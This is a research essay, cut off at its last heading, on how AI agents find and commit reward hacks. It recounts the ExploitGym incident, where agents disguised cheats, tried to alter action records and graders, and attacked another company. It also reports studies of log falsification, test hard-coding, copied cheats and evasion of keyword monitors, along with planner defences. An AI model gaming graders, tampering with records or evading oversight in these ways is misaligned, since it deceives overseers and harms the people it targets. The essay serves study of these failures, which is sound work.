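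Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include this check.

The belief was reasonable. The instructions said that other approaches would fail, and reading the ExploitGym paper had led the agents to expect a model to review transcripts. They did not form the belief by picking the most favourable of many noisy forecasts, so the optimizer's curse does not explain the error.

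The mistake influenced much of what the agents did next. METR believes that most message board activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack began was aimed at making a cheat look legitimate. The agents tried to change the target programs, the records of their own actions or the grading. These efforts led to the attack. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, such as its source code or how it worked.

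That last figure is tentative, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. The motives also overlapped, as 89 of the 100 agents showed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on this second motive and describes the agents as looking for solutions online. If that is the better account, the imagined check explains less of the attack, though it still explains why agents that already had the answer kept working.

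The false belief also did not start the cheating. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, so the agents mostly turned to cheating when they could not solve a task honestly. With an accurate belief, many would probably have submitted the flag and stopped. OpenAI would still have had false scores, but the attack on another company might not have happened.

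### Why a cautious belief can lead to worse conduct

A planner that exploits its simulator does harm by choosing a plan that the simulator overrates. If the simulator underrates a plan, the planner usually just misses an opportunity. The ExploitGym agents underrated a cheat that would have worked. This lowered the cheat in their ranking, and what they did next depended on the plan ranked below it.

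An example with made-up numbers shows why this matters. Let a pass be worth 1, and suppose the agent already has a stolen answer. If it expects no check on how it got the answer, it gives any submission of it a 95% chance. If it expects a check, it gives the plain submission a 5% chance and a disguised one 30%. An honest attempt has a 50% chance if the task is solvable and none if it is impossible. Effort costs 0.05 for the plain submission, 0.20 for the disguise and 0.10 for honest work. The value of each plan to the agent is then:

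| Plan | No check expected | Check expected |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the stolen answer | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Disguise it first | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Honest work on an impossible task | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Expecting a check makes the agent stop cheating and do the work on the solvable task, but disguise its cheating on the impossible one.

OpenAI's metagaming study contains a milder case of the first kind. The quiz instructions prohibited the model from using code. The model considered breaking the rule but decided to comply after reasoning that somebody might see it running the code. Complying was easy in this case, whereas the agents in the July incident had no honest way to pass.

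Pessimism can also lead an agent to believe it has little to lose. The agents called themselves "poisoned" if the flag had already appeared in their records, because they thought the scorer would disqualify them even if they later captured it properly. METR describes one such agent that had a large budget left when others asked it to sacrifice its run to learn about the scorer. It hesitated, then agreed, giving this reason: "own utility maybe already near zero".

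An agent with more to lose was more careful. Near the end of its run, it was over 90% sure that the agents' method gave the correct flag. It estimated that a riskier plan would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its submission, so it dropped the plan. Its reasoning is an unusually clear written example of an agent choosing between plans by their expected grades.

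Overestimates of the grader's strictness are also harder to correct. When an agent tries a hack that it overrates, it can learn of its mistake from the grade. An agent that wrongly expects a hack to fail may never submit it, so it never finds out that the hack would have passed. On ExploitGym, submitting ended the run, so an agent could not learn from its own grade. Some agents therefore gave up their own chances so that they could gather information for the others.

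*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows how real results can correct a predictor's optimism. A language model learned to propose AI experiments and was rewarded according to another model's predictions of their results. When the researchers left the predictor unchanged, the proposing model drifted towards experiments that the predictor overrated. The average gap between predicted and real reward reached about 2.0 after 96 training steps, and one overrated kind of proposal grew from 30% of the total to 79%. In a second version, the researchers updated the predictor with results from real experiments, and the share of these proposals fell to 8%. The gap was 0.85 after 96 steps and 0.17 after 128. The drift came from training, which changes the proposing model's weights, but correcting a predictor used in inference-time search also requires someone to run the overrated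 plans and record what happens.

The agents may have assumed that the check would be more lenient in some details than it was. They took great interest in altering the record of their actions but apparently none in altering their written reasoning, which openly discussed cheating. A scorer with the full transcript would have seen both. METR does not know why the agents ignored their reasoning, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on chains of thought may have taught the models that scorers don't read them.

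### Aiming at the wrong thing, or at no grader at all

An agent can know that it is being graded and still misjudge what earns a good grade. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which the model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model might correctly recognise that its alignment is being tested but conclude that following instructions always earns a high score, and so carry out the dangerous instructions.

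That example only illustrates the definition of metagaming, but the study's transcripts contain similar guesses. In the test that let a model falsify a log, the late o3 checkpoint considered whether a language model might be scoring how believable its answer was, or whether the score might depend on certain keywords. The testers wanted honesty, but a model that acted on the first guess would try to write a more convincing lie. The researchers could not tell from the reasoning why the model misbehaved, so the guess may not have caused the falsification.

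A more accurate model of the grader would help in these tests, because the graders reward what the designers want. In the earlier route-finding example, accuracy hurt because the test suite was weak. Whether an agent's understanding of its grader is good therefore depends on how well the grader matches the intended goal.

The remaining error is assuming there is a grader when there is none. When OpenAI reviewed the rare cases of metagaming in ordinary use, none of the confirmed samples showed the model recognising that it was deployed. A model that makes this mistake may spend effort on hidden tests that nobody will run, or tailor its answer to a grader when a user wants help.

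A model that expects some oversight in ordinary use can be right, since developers monitor some deployed models and may train later ones on their conversations. A model can also wrongly conclude that nobody is watching. If it behaved well only because it expected to be checked, it would then have no reason to keep doing so.

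## Are hacks found by reasoning at inference time or learned in training?

The agents on ExploitGym worked out a cheat, predicted how a scorer would treat it and changed their plans accordingly. Most reward hacks are much less elaborate, and a model could arrive at them without any planning. It might repeat a trick that earned reward in training, copy one from its input, or take a shortcut without considering the grader. Making a model plan more cautiously does not stop the hacks it commits out of habit.

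### Four explanations and their predictions

Take a coding agent that hard-codes the expected answers to the tests it can see. There are at least four ways it might have come to do this:

- **Planning.** The agent forecasts what the grader will accept, compares several ways of getting it, and finds that hard-coding is the cheapest.
- **Habit.** Hard-coding earned reward in training, so the agent now does it in similar situations, whoever is grading.
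- **Imitation.** The agent has seen hard-coded answers in its input, perhaps in a teammate's code, and continues the pattern.
- **Undeliberated shortcut.** The agent gets stuck and writes whatever makes the error message go away. It has not practised the trick and is not thinking about its grade.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | With more reasoning | With no reasoning | In a new environment | If the grader changes |
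|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | More hacks, especially obscure ones | Few hacks | New hacks that fit the environment | The agent adapts once it learns of the change |
| Habit | Little change | About as many hacks | The old trick, even where it doesn't work | The trick continues |
| Imitation | Little change | About as many hacks | Whatever the examples in view show | The agent follows the examples |
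| Undeliberated shortcut | Fewer hacks | The most hacks | Hacks wherever honest work is hard | Little change |

The predictions are only tendencies. More reasoning can make a planner more honest if it leads to a real solution or to the conclusion that somebody will catch the hack. A learned habit can also be a way of reasoning, such as always working out what the tests check, and then more reasoning gives the habit more chances to produce a hack.

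### What reasoning training does

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) varied both training and reasoning effort. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users did not want:

| Setting | What counts as a hack |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the conversation more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
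| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Advising the user to ignore an email about a replacement email assistant more often than one about a replacement Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging invalid sales |
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
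| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that the prompt links to high reward |

The effect of training was studied in four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the later model was trained from the earlier one with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model hacked 32% to 170% more often than the earlier one, depending on the pair. Averaged across the pairs, the hack rate rose in all but one setting. It rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301%, to about four times the earlier models' rate, in the coding settings, which include data entry.

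The large increase in hacking on coding tasks fits the explanation that hacks are habits learned in training, since developers trained all these models on mathematics and programming problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also note that Anthropic attributed some of Claude Sonnet 3.7's hard-coding to training that had rewarded it. But a habit of hard-coding to pass tests can't explain why models became more likely to log invalid sales or hide a rating link. Either the training taught something more general, or it made the models better at pursuing whatever metric their instructions set.

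Part of the increase probably reflects greater ability, since the earlier models often made too little progress on data entry to have a chance to hack. Three of the pairs also change two things at once, because only the later model writes out its reasoning. The OLMo pair is the only one in which both models reason, and it shows the smallest increase, 32%. That figure may understate the effect of training, because the developers had already trained the earlier OLMo model on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two of the study's other reasoning models.

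### What more reasoning does

The effect of reasoning effort was weaker. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at low and high effort. They set token budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 for three models and used the developers' "low" and "high" settings for the others. All six hacked more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. OpenAI's models showed the largest effect.

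The results also varied by setting, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. In the sales setting, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more.

The two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, could also answer without reasoning. Both hacked at least as often this way as they did at high effort, though they should have hacked least without reasoning if search were the only source of hacks. A little reasoning reduced their hacking, and a lot of reasoning brought some or all of it back.

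Two opposing effects could produce this pattern if brief reasoning lets the model reconsider a hasty shortcut and longer reasoning gives it time to find reasons or methods for hacking. A simple rule that more search leads to more hacking can't explain it. But this evidence comes from two models released in 2025, the two that hacked least, so the differences in hacking between their reasoning settings may be small.

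The settings are also a poor test of search because the hacks are easy to find. One prompt states which wrong answer will score highest, and the data-entry environment includes the grading program as a file that the model can read. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose hacks that weak models could carry out. A model in these settings mainly has to decide whether to use a hack, so the results measure its willingness to hack more than its ability to discover one.

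### Other ways of varying the amount of search

Raising a model's effort setting changes how much it edits and tests its work, as well as how many plans it compares. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents improve the algorithms used to train AI. When the researchers raised one group of agents from the lowest effort setting to the highest, the median number of evaluations they ran in four hours rose from 4 to 16, and their edits grew from 18 lines to 246. Across the study, the share of submissions that altered the learning algorithm itself rose from 8% to 64%. An agent at high effort therefore makes more ambitious changes and gets more feedback from its environment. If it also hacks more, the extra feedback could be the reason.

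More reasoning doesn't necessarily make an agent question its task, either. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that did not exist, so the correct response was to leave the code alone. When GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort was raised through four levels, its share of correct responses went from 61.5% to 65.8%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. An unnecessary edit is not a reward hack, but the result is evidence against the idea that agents act hastily only because they have too little time to think.

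*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) varied external search instead. Its agents had to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The researchers showed the agents tests of individual features but withheld tests that combined them. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its work and used the visible tests to select which version to keep or extend.

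The typical gap between the two pass rates stayed above zero throughout the search and grew in the later steps for several agents. The gap at the 90th percentile, which reflects the worst cases, often grew too.

The clearest hack came from a task to write a C compiler. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent came up with the lookup table, and the outer program selected it as the final answer because it had the higher score.

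Such cases were rare, however. Most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but not together, and Zhao and colleagues do not regard these failures as deliberate. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but raised it on the compiler task by 25. If agents had mainly been exploiting the missing tests, adding those tests should have helped more consistently. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, which suggests that much of the gap arose because models could not do the work.

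Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman, in which reinforcement learning after a model's initial training raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. As in the model pairs, training made a much larger difference than reasoning did in any of the effort studies.

### Training changes the subject of the reasoning

A model can reason more about its grader without reasoning for longer overall. In OpenAI's metagaming study, o3 reasoned more about its grader as capability training went on, even on a test where its reasoning stayed about the same length.

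OpenAI also found that, as training progressed, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be overseeing or scoring it. Early in training, it used these words rarely, and less often with this meaning. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice the change, so a monitor that looked for "grader" or "reward" could have missed it.

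An experiment that varies only reasoning effort can't detect this kind of change, because training has already shaped the content of the model's reasoning at every effort level.

### A hacker trained on honest answers

Training can encourage hacking even when every answer it reinforces is honest. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing them. The model hacked 28% of the time. They discarded these hacks and kept 146 honest solutions, with the reasoning that led to them.

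They then trained the model on these solutions without the instruction to hack. It hacked more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they trained it on the same solutions with the instruction left in place, it hacked less.

The likely cause is the reasoning. Half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, 32% with reasoning that stated an intention to pass them, and 20% with reasoning that noted a test was wrong. Without the instruction, nothing in the prompt called for this attention to the tests, so the model learned to think about them unprompted. It acquired a habit of considering the hack and used the hack on some new problems.

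The same data also made GPT-4o hack more, so the effect does not depend entirely on a model learning from its own output. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less after the training. This makes sense if they already thought about the tests and mainly learned from the honest endings. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, found that encouraging hacks while generating the data and removing the encouragement for training strongly induces hacking. Hacking decreases when the training prompts encourage it more than the generation prompts do.

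Turner took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a model's reasons for an answer matter as well as the answer. One reader replied that this treats two claims as one. Training on a line of reasoning clearly makes a model more likely to write that reasoning again. It may or may not strengthen the internal computation that produced the answer, since training favours whatever change makes the same words most likely. The experiment supports the first claim much more directly than the second.

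Another reader suspected that the filter was responsible, because discarding hacks leaves a larger share of problems on which hacking is unnatural. Training on the honest answers alone, without the reasoning, would help settle this, and the researchers agreed that it was worth trying.

They also think this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why today's leading models hack, since nobody trains those models with this mismatch of prompts. But the experiment shows that a developer who removes every rewarded hack could still end up with a model that hacks.

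### Hacks with little reasoning behind them

Some hacks need hardly any of the reasoning that precedes them. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small Qwen models on problems with loopholes. In one version of their mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number.

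The models learned to use these loopholes while writing reasoning that looked ordinary. One model reached a wrong result, then answered with the number in the prompt instead. Others solved the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the answer.

TRACE detects such hacks by cutting the chain of thought short at several points, forcing the model to answer each time, and recording how often the answer earns the reward. A hacking model can often earn the reward near the start of its reasoning, while an honest model usually needs most of it. TRACE plots the expected reward against the fraction of the reasoning used, and flags a response if the area under the curve is larger than the average for the same model before training. The length of the reasoning did not distinguish hacking models from honest ones, because it changed in much the same way in both.

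In one test, the researchers used a mix of problems with and without the disguised answer. They measured detection by the F1 score, which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. On mathematics, TRACE scored nearly 1, and a larger language model that read the whole chain of thought scored about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

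These hacks fit the habit explanation because training had taught the models where the loophole was, and they didn't need much of their written reasoning to exploit it. TRACE relies on the hack being easier than the task, so it should be better at catching habitual hacks like these than planned hacks that take long reasoning to find.

EleutherAI, a research group, set out in 2026 to forecast hacking early in training, on the assumption that a reasoning model would usually think about an exploit before using it. The researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on examples of exploits, then searched its reasoning on other kinds of exploit for words such as "cheat" and "bypass":

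| Checkpoint | Exploits found | Exploits with no such words in the reasoning | Typical position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

The exploits looked accidental at first and deliberate only later. However, the first row covers just four exploits, and a word search misses reasoning that describes a trick in other terms. The model also learned from examples of exploits instead of finding them through trial and error. Still, the order agrees with Beigi and colleagues' finding that their model at first defended its hacks as correct.

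However, a deliberate hack may not look deliberate in a model's written reasoning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu and colleagues describe agents that submitted code containing a hack that their reasoning either left out or presented as legitimate. The model could identify the same mechanisms as hacks but excused them when judging its own work.

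### Guessing an answer and then checking it

Inference-time search is plainly visible in some hacks on science benchmarks. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied what they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the correct answer by guessing, enumeration or numerical search when the problem called for a derivation. It occurred in 2.2% of cases on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct were solution hacks.

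These figures are probably too low, because the automated detector found only 61% of the hacks that specialists identified in 300 solutions.

The shortcuts differed by subject. In physics, two thirds of the hacks involved guessing a formula and then fitting or checking it. In chemistry, 60% involved proposing an answer, often from memory, and checking only that it was consistent with the question. Hacking was most common on problems with short answers that are easy to check. One model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed".

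This is search in the sense used throughout, with the conditions stated in the problem serving as the scorer. It also becomes more common where honest work is harder. Planning would produce this trend, but so would a habit of guessing whenever a derivation stalls, or a tendency to take whatever shortcut is available.

It is also debatable whether every case is a hack. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size by taking the sixth root of the product, then found them by testing nearby numbers. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of using the intended number theory. Yet every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six together proves that they are correct. The answer would satisfy someone who only wanted the primes, so the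 specification error lies in treating it as evidence of a particular skill.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

The most extensive evidence for imitation comes from agents that work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete the task. In most experiments the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and they could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

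These are the main results for that model, drawn from several experiments:

| What the agent had to go on | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
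| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

If agents choose actions by predicting their grade, seeing a cheat rejected should discourage them from using it. Many agents did respond this way, since far fewer cheated after a rejection than after an acceptance. But a third still cheated after a rejection, about five times the rate among agents working alone, so seeing the cheat made agents more likely to use it even when they also saw it fail. The response to the audit note is even harder to explain by planning, because the note described a penalty and two thirds of the agents cheated anyway.

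A planner might have had some reason to keep hacking. Agents could run the visible tests themselves and see their own hacks pass, which they might have trusted more than a teammate's label. The honest programs in the record had also failed, and if an agent cares only about acceptance, it does better to submit a hack that has a small chance of being accepted than correct code that has no chance.

Other results show that agents were not simply copying. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even when there was no cheat to copy, and every cheating agent that Vaid checked in the first experiment had written its own code. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labelled as accepted. Agents could see the same code in both cases, so the difference came from the label.

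Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat provides both a method and permission. A note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, and from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. The note should hardly have changed the score an agent expected from cheating, because the cheat still passed. At least for GPT-4.1, beliefs about what the designers would tolerate seem to have mattered as well as beliefs about the score.

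The influence did not last long. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The weights never changed in these experiments, so the influence depended on what was in each agent's input.

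Training still affects how susceptible a model is. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found almost the reverse ranking of developers, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking may depend on the task or the model version.

### How training and search may combine

Training and search need not be competing explanations. Training affects how readily a model thinks of a hack and how willing it is to use one, and reasoning determines how many ideas it considers. Suppose each idea has a fixed, independent chance of being a hack that works and that the model is willing to use, and suppose the model uses the first one it finds. The chance that it ends up hacking is then:

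| Chance per idea | 1 idea | 10 ideas | 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |

Training that raises the chance of finding the hack from 0.1% to 2% per idea has about the same effect as considering twenty times as many ideas. When a hack is obvious, as in the bottom row, the model will probably find it after a few ideas, and further reasoning adds little. That may be one reason why reasoning effort had a weak effect in the eight settings, where the hacks were obvious. More reasoning should matter most for hacks that are hard to find, which those settings did not include. This calculation also leaves out that a real model may find an honest solution first or decide against using a hack.

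During training, each process can also lead to the other. A model may find a hack by reasoning, earn reward for it, and become more likely to use it again without reasoning. Or it may stumble on a hack and only later learn to explain and look for it, which is closer to what EleutherAI observed. A finished model can therefore repeat a hack without planning, even if it first found the hack by planning.

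Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the developers' training records, so they could not tell how much of the hacking they measured came from hacks that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning it taught. OpenAI had the records for o3 and observed very few successful hacks during the part of training when the model's reasoning about graders became much more common, so the increase probably did not depend on a steady supply of rewarded hacks.

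## How does model-based reinforcement learning protect planners from model error?

If a reasoning model finds hacks by using its beliefs about the grader to plan, the protections developed for planners with learned simulators might help. The main ones date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers tested them mostly on simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant.

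Many of these experiments were offline, meaning that the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded experience and could not collect more. An offline agent cannot test its plans in reality, so it depends entirely on estimates of where its world model might be wrong.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The simplest defence is to lower the predicted reward wherever the world model is unsure. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the predicted reward $\hat{r}$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with

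$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates how wrong the world model may be and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 for plan A, with an uncertainty of 1, and 14 for plan B, with an uncertainty of 6:

| $\lambda$ | Plan A | Plan B | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | B |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 11 | B |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | A |
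| 2 | 8 | 2 | A |

The penalty comes with a guarantee if $\lambda u$ is always at least as large as the damage the model's error can do. At $\lambda = 1$, plan A is then really worth between 9 and 11, and plan B between 8 and 20. By picking A the planner is sure of at least 9, though it may be giving up as much as 11. Yu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies, for every other policy $\pi$,

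$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi),$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty that $\pi$ meets in the model. The factor of two appears because the model may underrate $\pi$ by $\lambda U(\pi)$ and the penalty then takes off the same amount again.

Nobody knows how to compute a $u$ that reliably bounds a neural network's error. Yu and colleagues trained several networks that each predict a range of next states, used the widest of these ranges as $u$, and tuned $\lambda$ by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. If the estimate for plan B were 1 instead of 6, the planner would pick B at $\lambda = 1$, regardless of B's true value.

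They tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark on which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The penalty raised the score on 11 of them compared with a similar method without it. The exception was a hopper dataset that included expert behaviour, where the score fell from 56 to 24, while imitating the recorded behaviour scored 112. In theory, a well-tuned penalty should only improve on the recorded behaviour, but *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose behaviour is in the data.

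The penalty is still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with another algorithm to train policies for real robots.

### Turning unknown territory into a dead end

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) makes the penalty all or nothing. It trains four networks on the same data and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold for a state and action, the pessimistic model sends the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a large negative reward at every step.

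A large predicted reward can outweigh a penalty more easily than a dead end. If the model wrongly predicted a reward of 100 for plan B, subtracting a penalty of 6 would leave 94, and the planner would choose it. With a threshold of 5, plan B leads to HALT whatever reward the model predicts. However, as Yu and colleagues point out, a penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

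The method assumes that the model really is accurate wherever the detector reports that it is. Let $\alpha$ be the largest error in this known region, measured as a difference in probabilities. If the starting states are known and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a policy's value in the pessimistic model, $\hat{J}_p$, satisfies

$$\hat{J}_p(\pi) \le J(\pi) + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

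Even a small $\alpha$ can matter over a long horizon. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy's discounted return cannot exceed 100, but with an error of 0.001, the model's estimate of that return can be about 20 too high.

Kidambi and colleagues compared planning in the pessimistic model with planning in an ordinary learned model. On the hopper, half-cheetah and two-legged walker tasks, the ordinary planner's real performance improved at first but could drop quickly after a few hundred updates. With the pessimistic model, real performance rose almost steadily, and the predicted value never greatly exceeded the real value.

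However, pessimism could not make up for poor data. On the half-cheetah task, the learned policy scored 6,028 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,698 with data from a random one. How far the learned policy falls short of the best one depends on how soon the best policy would reach states the data don't cover. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

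A recent variant, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends the simulation when it reaches an unknown region and gives no further reward, rather than imposing a large penalty. This is milder, but it discourages the agent only if continuing would have earned positive reward.

### Planning across several models

Ensembles can also protect a planner without any explicit penalty. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, trained several networks on the same data, starting from different random weights. They then trained a policy in simulation, picking one of the networks at random to predict each step, so the policy could not rely on the flaws of any one network. At regular intervals they checked how many of the $K$ networks predicted an improvement, and ended the round if the share

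$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{J}_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat{J}_k(\pi_{\text{old}})\right]$$

stayed below 70%. The method then collected more real data and started again.

With a single network on a simulated swimmer, predicted performance rose during a round of training while real performance fell. Performance improved with each increase from one network to 5, 10 and 20. Taking the average or median of the networks' predictions did not prevent the problem, and performance on the half-cheetah got worse late in training. This makes sense because an average of several simulators is itself a single simulator, with flaws that stay in the same place.

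*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a system that uses an ensemble to plan while acting. PETS simulates each candidate sequence of actions 20 times, spread over five networks, and averages the rewards. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

Averaging the rewards weakens any error that only one network makes. If one network predicts 14 for a plan and the other four predict 2, the average is 4.4, so the planner prefers plan A, which scores 10. If all five networks make the same mistake, the average is 14, and the planner cannot detect the error by checking whether the networks disagree.

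On the half-cheetah task, PETS needed 125 times less data than PPO, a popular method that learns without a world model. Much of the benefit came from using networks that predict a range of outcomes. A single network of this kind did better than an ensemble of networks that each predict one outcome, and an ensemble of networks that predict ranges generally did best.

The predicted range represents randomness in the environment, such as sensor noise, which remains however much data the agent collects, while disagreement between networks represents a lack of data. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted range can take arbitrary values far from the training data and disrupt planning. MOPO's original penalty has this weakness because it uses that range. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this type now typically use disagreement.

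Disagreement among models can also fail to expose their errors. In a 2021 study of the ball-and-cup task, Lutter and colleagues found that ensembles were not enough to prevent exploitation of model errors, possibly because networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake. If each of five networks had an independent 10% chance of overrating a plan, all five would overrate it in one case in 100,000. If their mistakes had a common cause, that could happen in as many as one case in ten.

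### Looking only a few steps ahead

A small error in one simulated step changes the starting point of the next, so errors accumulate. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) limits this by replacing a few long simulations with many short ones, each starting from a real recorded state and stopping after $k$ steps.

Their analysis shows when a longer branch is worthwhile. Let $J_k$ be the value estimated from $k$-step branches, $\varepsilon_m$ the model's error per step under the current policy, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ the amount by which this policy differs from the one that collected the data. After combining two terms, their bound is

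$$J(\pi) \ge J_k(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The first term shrinks as branches get longer, because they show more of what the current policy would do. The second grows as the model's errors build up. Adding a step to a branch of length $k$ improves the bound only while $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is half as large as the change in policy, and 11 steps if it is 90% as large. If the error is larger than the change, the best length is zero.

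In practice, developers can measure the model's error only under the old policy. If they assume the worst case for the new policy, the best choice under the bound is always not to use the model at all. Janner and colleagues justified short branches by measuring how the error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

The hopper did best when the branches lengthened from 1 to 15 steps over training, but single-step branches retained much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate to be useful. The hopper's predicted and real rewards matched closely, which suggests the policy exploited its model little, if at all. The ant did as well after 300,000 real steps as it did after 3 million with a leading method that had no world model.

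Short branches prevent errors from accumulating, but they can't prevent a single large one. The ball can pass through the bottom of the cup in a moment, and the safe horizon calculated earlier for such an error was only two steps. With a fixed length, branches are also as long in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the model is reliable and adjusts the length of each branch to match.

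### Trying the plan and retraining the model

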